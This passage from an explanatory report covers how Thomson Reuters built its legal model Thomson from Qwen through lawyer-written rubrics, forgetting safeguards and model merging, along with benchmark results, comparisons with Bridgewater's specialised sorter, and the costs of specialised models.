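Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, built a model called Thomson from Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and news work. The company did test the model's general performance.

In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) explains how the company used its lawyers' judgement. Senior lawyers spent months writing rubrics for difficult research questions, where a good answer might need 15 components and a plausible one might contain only 9. Other lawyers chose between answers by judging which would better serve a particular client at a particular stage of a case. Some of this judgement isn't in textbooks. For example, an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) matters in most commercial contracts but seldom in a confidentiality agreement, so a model that flags it there wastes a lawyer's time. When lawyers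 agreed with each other less, the company took this as a sign that the task was badly specified.

The technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues in *Thomson* describes several safeguards. The developers tracked general abilities at every stage, included general material in about a third of the text used for further pre-training, and left out a separate SFT stage because it had caused rapid forgetting. After the further pre-training, they merged the model with its earlier version. They had tried low-rank adapters, lower learning rates and shorter training, but each reduced legal learning about as much as it reduced forgetting. Training hard and then keeping only part of the change led to more legal learning and less forgetting.

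The table compares the original Qwen, the model after a first stage that changed its values and political leanings, and the finished Thomson.

| Test | Original Qwen | After the values stage | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| General average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
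| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

The general average rose by 3.2 points, but by only 0.9 points without the long-document test. The improvement on that test appeared before any legal training, so the lawyers' judgement can't have caused it.

Factuality fell by 2.5 points and robustness, one of the safety tests, by 6.4, although Chen and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting. Most of these losses also occurred in the values stage. After that, coding fell by only one point, and factuality and robustness partly recovered. This is encouraging for the hospital, because the stages that added legal expertise seem to have done little general harm. But those stages also included general training meant to restore lost abilities, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lawyers' preferences.

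Thomson Reuters also had experts compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. The experts preferred Thomson to each of five rival systems in 53 to 62 percent of conversations. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and news, while its rivals could search only the web. SiliconANGLE reports that when every model had only the web, Thomson was broadly competitive with the leading ones.

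### Why a company may not test general performance

Bridgewater reported no tests of general performance for its document sorter, and may not have needed any. The sorter receives a document and returns a label or a position in the text. Staff can use another model to write poems or computer programs, so they won't notice if the sorter no longer can. Losing such abilities can even be a reasonable tradeoff for a smaller, cheaper model that does one job well.

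A single-purpose model still needs tests on new material. Bridgewater AIA Labs acknowledges that specialised training risks overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a rule that works on new ones. The investors' judgement could also change. If a dispute over Greenland began to move markets, articles about it that they had considered irrelevant would become relevant, and the sorter would need new labels.

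The commercial case for such models rests partly on cost. At a cost per task 13.8 times lower, a firm's annual spending of $100,000 on a general model would fall to about $7,200, though the saving must also cover the experts' time and the model's training. Companies may also want more control. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that a company that gives its most valuable data to a leading AI lab risks competing with a product built on it, while a company that trains an open model can keep both the data and the parameters. For a similar reason, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, wants law firms to be able to build and own specialised models. The Decoder also points out that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab both have a commercial interest in this argument.

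A broader model costs much more to develop. Chen and colleagues put the cost of Thomson's final training run at under $450,000, but that of its total development at about $40 million, including staff, experts and research that the company can reuse. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that the company changed its starting model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared. A hospital that switched models in this way could reuse its physicians' rubrics but would have to retest the letters and code after each change.
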